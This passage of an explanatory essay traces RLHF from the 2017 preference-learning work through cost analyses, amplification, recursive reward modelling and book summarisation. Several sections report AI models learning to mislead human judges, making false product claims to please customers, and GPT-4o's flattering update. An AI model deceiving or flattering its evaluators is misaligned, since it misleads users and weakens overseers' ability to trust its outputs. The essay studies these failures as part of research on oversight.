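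Chandna and colleagues then restored the passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. This is strong evidence that the original result does not show what ordinary RLHF does to a model that could have answered correctly, but weaker evidence about the cause. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. So the shortened passages cannot be the whole explanation, although the critics say they are. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had milder faults, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if those faults explained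 most of the effect there.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend the missing passages as realistic because people with limited time cannot check a long document either. That is a fair description of many judges, but the 2024 paper did not mention leaving the passages out and presented its training as standard practice. The passage experiment shows something narrower than the paper's title suggests. When neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth, training can still make wrong answers more persuasive to people who have the passage. The programming result is better evidence that this can happen when the model has most of the information it needs.

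*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to that of the robot hand. A small language model acted as a shop assistant for a customer who could see only the prices of three products. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, and compared the model before and after RLHF aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed in 20.9 percent of cases before training and 84.5 percent after that the product had it. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent.

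The researchers also estimated what the model took to be true, using the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. By this rough measure, it had not become much more confused about the products, but its claims no longer matched its information. The reward encouraged this because a customer who has just heard good news is satisfied until the product arrives. The result shows that training on early approval can produce this mismatch, but the models were small, and a company could ask customers whether they were satisfied a month later instead.

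Such findings matter more as people become less able to judge answers for themselves. Jan Leike, one of the 2017 authors, says in a talk called *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people paid to evaluate chatbot answers can still usually tell good ones from bad, but he expects this to change. He offers some evidence of what might happen then. When his former team at OpenAI trained large models on labels from much smaller ones, the large models often outperformed the smaller ones on ordinary language tasks, but barely did so at predicting which answer people prefer. If people become less capable than the models they train, RLHF may leave much of a model's ability unused. Leike calls this reasoning by analogy, since people differ from small models.

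Leike also describes a test with school arithmetic that rewarded correct solutions rather than human approval. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model trained on true correctness misled people far less. The tasks and time limits differed, so both findings may be right, but his result suggests that work can become harder to judge even without a reward for fooling anyone.

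### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A commercial case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act impulsively. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The model congratulated the user on something "incredibly powerful".

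OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. In its first explanation, which a user quoted on OpenAI's forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

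The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automatic tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of them measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

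As with the hand, approval could not reveal a fault that people approved of, and the repair began when somebody noticed it. OpenAI afterwards promised to test for flattery before each release and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics are good. Its account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, and it includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between feedback from users, who choose whether to press a button, and from paid annotators, who follow a guide. The 2017 contractors were annotators, so the episode is better evidence about rewarding a product for pleasing its customers than about the original arrangement, though annotators can also have tastes that a guide does not remove.

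### Christiano's reply

Christiano had long expected consequences to be hard to evaluate, and he does not dispute that judges are the weak point. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he accepts that RLHF produces models that avoid bad-looking behaviour, and that "some things which look fine but are actually bad" would get through.

Some critics conclude that the method hides problems and makes them harder to study, but Christiano thinks it makes this easier. Researchers can still train models without the method, or train a model on a weak overseer's judgments and have a stronger overseer check the results. They most want to examine agents that mislead their overseers, and they can produce realistic examples only if they have a working way to train agents on an overseer's judgments. Until they have one, a system's faults will mostly be crude ones that people can fix by other means.

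The later research supports him on this. Wen and colleagues and Liang and colleagues could not have run their studies without RLHF, and both followed his approach of training on a limited judge's feedback and checking the results against better information. The robot hand, also a product of the 2017 method, gave researchers a real example of a worry that had been mostly hypothetical.

But his argument explains only why the basic method had to come first, not why the first tests of it left this difficulty out. Once the agents were learning, the 2017 team could have given them a synthetic judge with a blind spot, such as a program that ignored the forces at the joints or had only one camera view of the scene, and measured how far the true score fell as the judge's approval rose. This test would have needed no language model and no extra contractors.

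Christiano also concedes in his reply that the 2017 results do not show that human oversight works when judges can be fooled. He defends the experiment as preparation for methods that would address this problem, including AI help for the judges, so much of its value for oversight depends on whether those methods succeed. He writes that if the whole approach were impractical, this would be a powerful argument against the work, because most of its benefits would not be real. He doesn't think it is impractical. But his reasons concern how far AI can advance before the difficulties become serious and whether simple countermeasures will prevent deception, and experiments with Atari agents could not provide evidence on either question.

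## How cheap the feedback was, and whether it stayed cheap

The cost of human feedback depends on how many judgments a system needs, how long each takes, and how much the judge is paid per hour. In the 2017 experiment, all three were low. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and they needed no expertise, only a short guide and, for Atari, five minutes of play. Christiano and colleagues put the human time at 30 minutes to five hours per task.

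### The bill for one Atari run

Those hours are slightly optimistic. At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons for a robot take 35 to 58 minutes, but 5,500 for an Atari game take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. Ibarz and colleagues, whose contractors judged clips of the same length a year later, allowed for 750 answers an hour, which would make it 7.3 hours for an Atari game. Christiano and colleagues also give a lower limit of fifteen minutes in their introduction, but none of their human runs on the original tasks can have been that short. Seven hundred answers in fifteen minutes would leave 1.3 seconds for each, less than the length of a clip. Fifteen minutes would be about enough for 350 comparisons, but only the synthetic runs used so few.

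"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compares the costs of labour and computing in a footnote. A virtual machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics chip cost about $700 a month on Google's cloud, and an Atari run took about a day, so the computing for a run cost about $25. Answering 5,000 comparisons takes roughly five hours, which comes to about $36 at the US minimum wage, though the contractors may have earned more.

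Christiano and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of human answers further already brings diminishing returns, because computing costs about as much as human labor. The prices here support that conclusion. A run costs $61, of which $36 goes to human answers and $25 to computing. Halving the number of comparisons would save $18, or 30 percent of the total, and a method that needed no human answers would still cost $25.

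But the claim about diminishing returns depends on the wage. If a specialist charging $100 an hour had spent the five hours giving feedback, the run would have cost $525, and a method that needed a tenth of the answers would have cut that to $75. Christiano and colleagues made the claim in their first preprint, in June 2017, and kept it in the 2023 revision, but they left it and the dollar figures out of the conference version.

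OpenAI and DeepMind still called for further reductions in the amount of human feedback in their blog posts, and Leike and colleagues thought these reductions necessary before the method could work on real-world problems. Feedback can be cheap and still need reducing, because it also takes time. A laboratory can easily afford $36, but the owner of a household robot is unlikely to watch five hours of clips.

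The bill also doesn't include the effort of having people available at the right times. People had to answer questions throughout training, so contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet, and they sometimes had to wait because the server had run out of clips. In the follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues, training ran for 500 rounds, and annotators answered questions roughly every six hours, or every 12 rounds. That works out to some 40 sessions over ten days, for about nine hours of work in total.

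### What fraction people saw

The published accounts differ on how much of the agent's behaviour people reviewed. The preprint's abstract gives less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with the environment. The abstract Christiano and colleagues published at the conference and DeepMind's post both give about 0.1 percent. The paper's conclusion claims a reduction of "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or a factor of about 1,000. No calculation accompanies any of these figures, but the paper contains the numbers needed for one.

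An Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps, each of them one decision by the agent. People answered 5,500 comparisons, and each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps:

5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 steps

275,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.55 percent

People saw about one step in 180 and made one judgment for every 9,000 steps or so. The paper's factor of 1,000 lies between these two ratios. At 15 decisions a second, 50 million steps are about 926 hours of play, so needing only five to seven hours of human work cut human time by a factor of about 130 to 185.

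"Less than 1 percent" is therefore correct for Atari if it refers to footage. The 0.1 percent is probably the factor of 1,000 written as a percentage. DeepMind's post and the first preprint both date from June 2017, so it was not a later correction. Ibarz and colleagues counted the footage in their longest schedule, 340,000 steps out of 50 million, and went back to "less than 1 percent".

The difference matters for amplification, because an overseer who costs 100 times as much as the behaviour she judges would add 55 percent to the cost of training rather than 10 percent.

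For the new behaviours, the fraction was higher, and neither of these two cases fits the abstract's figure of less than 1 percent. The backflip took less than an hour of human time for 70 hours of simulated experience, a ratio of a little over 70 to 1 between experience and human time. If its clips lasted 1.5 seconds, like those in the other robot tasks, its 900 pairs contained 45 minutes of footage, or 1.1 percent of the total. The Enduro agent that learned to keep level with other cars trained for 4 million frames, and its 1,300 comparisons contained 65,000 steps. That is 1.6 percent if a frame means a step, or 6.5 percent if it means a single screen image, because the agent acts once every four images.

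Yet these behaviours needed far less human work than a full Atari run. The percentage people reviewed was higher only because the agents practised for less time. An inefficient RL algorithm lowers the percentage by making agents practise longer. If the Atari agents had needed 500 million steps and the same 5,500 answers, people would have reviewed only 0.055 percent of the behaviour for the same amount of work. The fraction reviewed is therefore a poor measure of feedback efficiency, and the number of answers needed to reach a given level of performance is a better one.

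By that better measure, a person's answer was usually worth somewhat less than a program's, often about 0.6 times as much in Atari and as little as half as much in the robot tasks. At 3.6 seconds per answer, a contractor therefore needed about six seconds to provide the equivalent of one perfect judgment of an Atari clip, which is still very little time. The ratio is mainly useful as a warning about later research, most of which counts synthetic answers. Real judges might have to give up to twice as many, though the 2017 evidence supports this only as a rule of thumb.

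### Making each answer go further

A comparison conveys very little information. Someone who answers 750 questions an hour, each with at most a few possible answers, communicates only a few hundred bits. Ibarz and colleagues tried to improve on this by giving the agent recordings of an expert game tester before asking any questions. The agent then began with some idea of how to play, so the early clips contained something worth judging. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

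The saving was larger in Qbert, where 1,133 comparisons with the recordings gave better results than 6,800 without them. Recording the tester's play took 84 minutes, and 1,133 answers take another hour and a half, so about three hours of human work gave better results than nine hours of comparisons alone. But somebody has to be able to play the game, a requirement that learning from comparisons was meant to remove.

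In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents made no progress from comparisons alone, even with all 6,800. They hardly ever reached a reward by chance, so in most pairs neither clip showed anything of value. More comparisons like these, however cheap, would probably have made little difference.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried to make the reward model learn from fewer answers. Starting it with parts of a network already trained to recognise photographs helped slightly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested in 2016 that learning from unlabelled examples could help, but when they tried a leading technique for this, it brought little improvement and made training less stable.

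*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), from Berkeley, had more success with simulated robots. In the 2017 system, the first clips show random twitching, which is hard to judge and gives the reward model little information. The PEBBLE agent practises alone before anyone judges it, and earns a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already been in. The reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current situation and a near neighbour among its earlier ones. By the time a person sees any clips, the agent can make a variety of distinct movements for them to compare.

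Like Ibarz and colleagues, they updated the rewards for the agent's past experience and reused it, so a human's answer late in training also changed what the agent learned from its early practice.

Lee and colleagues tested this on three running and walking tasks. A program judged the comparisons, and each result came from ten runs. With 1,400 comparisons, their agents matched agents trained on the true reward. Their version of the 2017 method, which used a newer RL algorithm, did not match agents trained with that same algorithm on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. Adding the solitary practice to that version improved it on two of the three tasks, so part of the gain came from better questions rather than the choice of RL algorithm.

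They also gave feedback themselves, and taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017. At three to five seconds an answer, 50 comparisons take about four minutes at most. As in 2017, the researchers were the judges and the evidence is a video, so nobody can say whether the two backflips are equally good. But an 18-fold reduction is hard to dismiss, and it means that the 2017 method used far more answers than necessary. It also illustrates diminishing returns, because cutting an hour of minimum-wage work to four minutes saves less than $7.

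### From clips to text

Applying the method to language models changed the amount of feedback and the work each answer took. OpenAI's researchers published three well-known applications to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to continue a text in a particular style and to write summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) concentrated on summaries, mainly of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained models to handle a wide range of requests.

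| Work | Task | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Continuing a text in a given style | 5,000 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Summarising | 60,000 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summarising Reddit posts | about 65,000 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Following instructions | rankings of four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts |

The 2019 and 2022 counts use different units. In 2019 a comparison was a choice of the best of four texts. The 2022 rankings each covered four to nine answers, which gives six to 36 pairs per ranking and somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs in total.

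The task in the first row took about as many answers as one Atari game, which is surprising, since there are vastly more possible texts than positions in Pong. The likely reason is that the language model could already write before anyone judged its output. People's answers only had to teach it which style they wanted, whereas the Atari agent had to learn everything from the rewards. Summaries took twelve times as many answers, so prior training does not keep the number low for every task.

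Each answer also took longer, because a judge has to know what the original post contains to compare two summaries of it. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training data took thousands of hours of labellers' time. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, 65,000 comparisons would have taken 65 hours. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, about 30 times as long as for a pair of Atari clips. Labellers may have spent some of those hours on practice and checking, but reliable judgments would require that time too.

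Many later developers also stopped asking for feedback during training, although this had proved important in the 2017 experiment. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most systems collect comparisons once, from fixed models, which is an "inefficient use of expensive human feedback". The practice is now returning, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes asking for new answers during training as increasingly important.

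The strongest evidence that collecting comparisons during training saves labels comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which tested versions of Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters. The baseline collected every comparison from the original model, then fitted a reward model, then used that to train the language model. The new algorithm updated both models after every 64 comparisons and used an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to decide which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it did as well as the baseline with 200,000. The 2017 team had also chosen questions by uncertainty, with little benefit, possibly because their three small networks estimated it poorly.

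Asghari and colleagues also expect a million comparisons to improve their algorithm as much as a billion would improve the baseline. They extrapolated this from 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the projection extends the baseline's curve to 5,000 times as much data as they used. The tenfold gain deserves much more weight because they measured it.

However, a reward model answered all of these questions instead of people. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It turned the difference between two rewards into a probability using the same Bradley–Terry formula that the smaller reward models assume, so it fitted that assumption perfectly, which real people may not. It also graded the finished models. The results are good evidence that the algorithm quickly learns one consistent judge's preferences, but weaker evidence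 that it would do the same with a changing group of contractors.

The simulator is itself an example of AI judgments replacing human ones. At two minutes each, 200,000 comparisons would take people about 6,700 hours, and the researchers needed a fresh set for each of several algorithms. The simulator was trained on earlier human comparisons, so it reuses that work across many experiments but cannot supply a judgment that those people were unable to make. Ibarz and colleagues also used a program as the judge in most of their experiments, and Lee and colleagues did so in all of their benchmarks. Research on using human feedback efficiently has mostly relied on simulated feedback, presumably because human feedback is still too slow and expensive to collect for every experiment.

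### The price of an expert

When the work requires expertise, people can cost far more than computing. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang found that the main data-labelling companies' estimated 2024 revenues totalled about 3.1 times the computing costs of that year's leading models. This ratio is rough and probably too high, because the revenues include all the labelling these companies sold, while the computing costs exclude experiments done before the final training runs.

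Zhu and Kang also describe a smaller project, SkyRL-SQL, whose developers trained a model to turn questions into database queries. Training used $360 of computing. Zhu and Kang estimate that the 600 training examples would cost about $60,000 to produce, at $100 each, which is 167 times the computing cost. An Atari judgment cost about 0.7 cents at the 2017 rate, so one of these examples costs as much as about 14,000 Atari judgments.

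Writing a problem with a checkable answer takes an expert much more work than choosing between two clips, and the $100 figure is an assumption. Zhu and Kang point out that even if the figure were ten times too high, the human work would still cost about 17 times as much as the computing. At $100, a method that needed a tenth of the examples would cut the total cost by almost 90 percent, so the 2017 conclusion about diminishing returns does not hold for a project like this one.

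### The method's share of the saving

The method kept the number of judgments small by using a reward model. Without one, somebody would have had to watch all 926 hours of an Atari agent's practice, instead of working for five to seven hours. PEBBLE shows that the number of judgments could fall much further for robots, and the DeepMind results suggest the same for text.

The simplicity of the robot tasks helped keep the number of comparisons low. Their true rewards are formulas with nothing more complicated than squares and products of the robot's measurements. Christiano and colleagues say that if these had been their only tasks, a simpler kind of reward model would have been enough. Seven hundred comparisons can convey a goal that simple, but they might not be enough for a goal with many exceptions.

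Each judgment was cheap only because of the task being judged. Suppose an Atari run had used the same reward model, formula and agent, and had needed the same 5,500 answers, but each answer had taken two minutes, like a comparison of summaries. The labour would have taken 183 hours and cost about $1,330 at the minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. If each answer had taken an expert an hour, at $100, the labour would have cost $550,000.

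Replacing a four-second judgment that anyone can make with an hour of an expert's time raises the cost per judgment by a far larger factor than the reward model saved. A reward model should still reduce the number of judgments needed when they are difficult, and each one avoided then saves far more money. But oversight was affordable in 2017 mainly because people without expertise could judge the clips at a glance.

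## Whether the work led on to amplification

Christiano wanted to use amplification for work that nobody can judge at a glance. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he planned to have the 2017 method working on language models in the first half of 2018 and to build a first amplification prototype with them around the end of that year. He later called both timelines about 2.5 times too optimistic. If he counted from the paper's release in June 2017, the corrected dates are December 2019 and March 2021. OpenAI published its first paper on training language models this way in September 2019 and its closest attempt at the prototype in September 2021.

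Christiano told 80,000 Hours, in *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, that amplification involves two problems. One is how to train an AI system when the overseer is smarter than the system. The other is how a person working with several copies of that system behaves as an overseer. The 2017 experiment addressed part of the first. Whether it led on to amplification depends mostly on how far its successors got with the second.

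### The move to language

In mid-2017, Alec Radford of OpenAI helped Christiano build a prototype with LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The results didn't look promising enough to scale up, so they dropped it. Christiano notes that transformers, the networks behind the GPT models, had not yet been released. He gives no figures, so it is hard to say whether the feedback method itself had problems or the language models were too weak.

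The failure mattered because amplification more or less requires language. A person can split a question among copies of an assistant only if the copies can understand and answer the parts, which no Atari agent can do.

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, in which AI systems argue for competing answers and a person decides between them. Like amplification, debate uses AI systems to help a person with questions she could not settle alone. In amplification, a separate copy of the assistant answers each smaller question, whereas in debate each debater defends a position. Irving was even more convinced than Christiano that this work should be done with language models. In 2018 he started a larger team to train them on human feedback. The team first had to build much of the software for working with such large models.

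### Amplification without people

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues published this line of work's first experiment on amplification. It tested amplification by itself, without human feedback. A short hand-written program took the person's place, and the tasks were five puzzles about numbers and networks.

In one puzzle, each of 64 positions points to another position, and the task is to find the position reached after following the pointers a given number of times. The program can look up a single step. To find where 40 steps lead from position 7, it queries a copy of the agent for the position 20 steps on, then queries a copy for the position 20 steps after that. At first the agent's answers are random, so the program can handle only two or three steps, which it can look up itself. The agent learns to give those answers directly. The program can then combine them to answer questions about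 four to seven steps, and the agent learns those answers too. After three more rounds, each roughly doubling the number of steps, the agent can answer questions about up to 63 steps.

The agent learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than an agent trained on the correct answers. Training took about twice as much computation per question. Christiano and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers, and used it in place of the program for most of the oversight. They therefore needed to consult the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

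The second network serves much the same purpose as the 2017 reward model. It replaces an overseer who would take too long to consult every time, and it has to keep learning because the agent's answers change. But it predicts questions and answers rather than preferences. The amplification experiment used no comparisons or learned reward, so Christiano and colleagues could have run it even if the Atari work had failed completely.

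"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" acknowledges that its experiment doesn't show whether people can split up interesting real-world questions. The experiment does show that training can be stable when the only source of correct answers is an overseer who depends on the agent. This was worth checking, because the agent's early mistakes could plausibly have fed back into its own training and never gone away.

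### Keeping the learned reward

The 2017 paper's three DeepMind authors, Leike, Martic and Legg, stayed closer to its method. All three worked on *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), which proposes "recursive reward modeling". The user first trains an agent with a reward model, as in 2017. That agent then helps the user judge the behaviour of a second, more capable agent, whose reward model learns from these assisted judgments. The second agent can help train a third, and so on.

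Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train an assistant for each by ordinary reward modelling. The user then judges the novel using the assistants' reports.

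The proposal assumes that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and his co-authors mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. The assistants also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the novel's plot is original, for example, the agent may learn to copy an existing one. Nobody knew whether an assistant's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next agent.

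"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling", a 2018 DeepMind paper, describes recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling in place of supervised learning. This is the clearest link between the 2017 experiment and amplification, because the 2017 system is the part that the scheme repeats. Within 17 months of the experiment, researchers at both OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted some version of amplification, although the DeepMind team had shown no sign of it in 2017. However, the 2018 paper reports no tests of the scheme with assisted judges, and it states that success is not guaranteed.

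### Unaided judges of text

Irving's team finished its first project in 2019. In it, Ziegler and colleagues kept the main parts of the 2017 system but gave people four texts to choose from instead of two, because reading the prompt takes time and a person who has read it can make more than one comparison.

They also started from the language model GPT-2 and added a penalty for moving too far from it. The reward for a text became

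R = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

where r is the reward model's prediction, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a text ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is 2.3β. This keeps the model near the kind of text that people have judged, where the reward model's predictions are most reliable. The 2017 system had no such restraint and relied on new comparisons to correct errors.

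The method worked well for continuing a text in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86 to 88 percent of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. The models became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. Judges preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article.

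Ziegler and colleagues had told the judges to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and a copied sentence is almost always accurate. Some judges apparently looked for copying as a quick way to check a summary. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time and with the judges 46 percent of the time. Guessing would give 25 percent. Unaided judgment was therefore already causing problems on texts of a few paragraphs, before the sequel had tried any hard task.

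They also repeated the 2017 comparison between continuing to ask for feedback and collecting it all at the start. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained with continued feedback 71 percent of the time, and the other model's summaries were often inaccurate. Continued feedback made no difference for the style tasks.

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues dealt with the disagreement between judges and researchers by training the judges. The researchers gave the judges detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and commented on their work. They also sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches, instead of collecting answers during training. The judges now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one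 another (73 percent).

Training on human feedback improved the summaries a great deal. People preferred those from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the users' summaries. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters was still preferred about 65 percent of the time after a correction for summary length.

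Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that they themselves would judge to be good, and hired people because they couldn't make all the comparisons alone. The Atari contractors worked under the same arrangement. Training brought the judges up to the researchers' standard but could not take them past it. Both papers present the work as preparation for something harder. Ziegler and colleagues cite the proposals for debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as a reason to work on language, because an agent has to be able to talk to its overseer to help them. But neither experiment gave the judges any help from AI.

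### Summaries of whole books

Christiano writes that his team then began on simple settings in which people needed AI systems to handle parts of a task. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. Christiano and Leike, who had moved to OpenAI, managed the team. The procedure works as follows:

1. A program cuts a book into about 200 sections of roughly 500 words.
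2. People write summaries of some sections, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. The model writes several summaries of a section, and people compare them in pairs. A reward model learns from their choices, and RL trains the summariser on the predicted reward.
4. The program joins 10 to 13 of the model's section summaries into one text. People write summaries of this text and compare the model's attempts, and the same model trains on these answers as well.
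5. The program joins the new summaries, up to eight at a time, and the process repeats until one summary covers the whole book. This usually happens three levels above the original sections.

The model also sees its earlier summaries from the same level, so that it knows what has happened in the story so far.

In the fourth step, the model helps the judge by condensing the text beforehand. The summary she judges covers 5,000 words or more of the novel, but she reads only a page or two. Wu and colleagues found that people took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, while a set of three comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes at any level. They estimated that this made each answer more than 50 times faster to obtain.

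"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and then rated the model's from one to seven. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored six, and over 15 percent scored five. On average they were still much worse than the human summaries, and they often read like lists of events. A person with 12 hours could have written a better one. But nobody had trained a model to summarise whole novels from human feedback before, and the people whose feedback trained this one had not read the books.

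Wu and colleagues call their method a specific case of iterated amplification, with two simplifications. A program always splits the book the same way, so nobody has to work out which questions to ask. They also leave out the step in which the assistant learns to produce the final answer directly. The finished model still needs the whole tree of smaller summaries for each book, partly because it can take in only a few pages at a time.

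The model's summaries, which were meant to help the judges, also hid errors from them. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a woman for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that section and summarized it as a marriage proposal. At the next level, the judge compares new summaries against the model's earlier one, so a summary that repeats the mistake looks accurate and one that leaves it out looks incomplete. The people judging OpenAI's simulated robot hand had a similar difficulty because the camera angle hid what the hand was really doing. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let judges consult the original text, but this would have complicated the software and the task, and their models could not have processed enough text to make use of it.

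The results on assisted feedback are discouraging, because the judgments that relied most on AI help added nothing measurable. Some models trained only on the opening of each book (10 to 13 sections and a single summary of their summaries) did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. The last of the large models trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

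Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this and did not rule out chance or a bug. They suggest, among other explanations, that people agreed with each other less when given less coherent summaries. If so, the assistant was not yet good enough to help with the higher levels. They also generally found that more training on the lowest level improved the summaries one level up, though they did not measure this carefully. This fits the idea that a better assistant produces better material for the next stage, but it doesn't establish that the assistant made anyone a better judge.

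### The experiment that is still missing

There is a good case that the 2017 work led on to amplification. Many of the same people did the later work, they had described it beforehand as the purpose of the 2017 work, and the book experiment used the 2017 reward model with judges who had AI help. Christiano adds that debate and recursive reward modelling build directly on RLHF because they also learn a reward from an expensive overseer. This is true of those two proposals, but not of the 2018 amplification experiment.

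None of the experiments in this sequence showed that amplified human judgment can train a system to do work that people could not judge unaided. The 2018 agent learned to answer questions that its overseer could not answer alone, but the overseer was a program, and the researchers already knew how to split every question. The 2021 judges were real people, but they could have judged the summaries by reading the books, as those who graded the final results did. AI help saved them time, and it may have made their judgments less accurate.

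Christiano's 2023 post suggests that he would agree. Among the future work that excites him, he lists training AI systems to answer more correctly where overseers can't easily judge the results and no other feedback on them exists. He designed amplification to solve this problem, and in 2023 he still described solving it as future work.

A convincing test would need questions that the judges cannot answer reliably even with plenty of time, but that the researchers can answer by asking experts or running code. The same people would judge a system's answers with and without help from copies of the system. The researchers would train one system on each set of judgments and grade both against the true answers. If the system trained on assisted judgments did clearly better, and improved again when it became the assistant for a second round, amplification would have worked in the sense Christiano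 intended. If it became more convincing but no more accurate, that would count heavily against the approach.

Leike describes a partial test in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. His former team at OpenAI had people insert bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming tasks, then used RLHF to train a critic model to point out flaws. The critic missed fewer inserted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did. The team then asked people to tell working programs from faulty ones without running the code or writing tests. Those who had the critic's help were more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Leike calls the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hopes a stronger model would give a clearer one. Even a clear result would have shown only whether the critic helped people judge programs. Someone would still have had to train a system on the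 improved judgments and check whether it did better work.

His team had more success making the work easier to judge. They trained two models to convince a small checking model, one with correct solutions to school arithmetic problems and the other with wrong ones. As the training went on, people became better and faster at telling right solutions from wrong ones. But the training needed the correct answers from the start, so in this form it can't be used where nobody has them.

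In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained several weaker language models on easier, labelled examples and merged their predictions, token by token, into a single supervisor for a stronger model. The stronger model improved significantly, both on data similar to the training data and on other kinds. This supports the assumption behind amplification that several weak systems together can supervise better than one. However, no person split a question or weighed the answers, so the result does not show whether a person with AI assistants can judge work that she could not judge alone.

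## How the method became a product technique, and whether that sped up AI

The 2020 work on summaries led to the method's use in OpenAI's products as well as to the book experiment. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the work refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and that some of his team began applying it to the models OpenAI sold. Ryan Lowe eventually led this effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike took over the original team.

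OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 had been trained to continue text from the internet, which made it awkward to use. If a customer typed a question, it might continue with more questions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained on the podcast TalkRL that such a model has no indication of whether the person wants a serious answer, a joke or a riddle. Customers got better results by putting a few worked examples before their request, but this took skill.

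### InstructGPT

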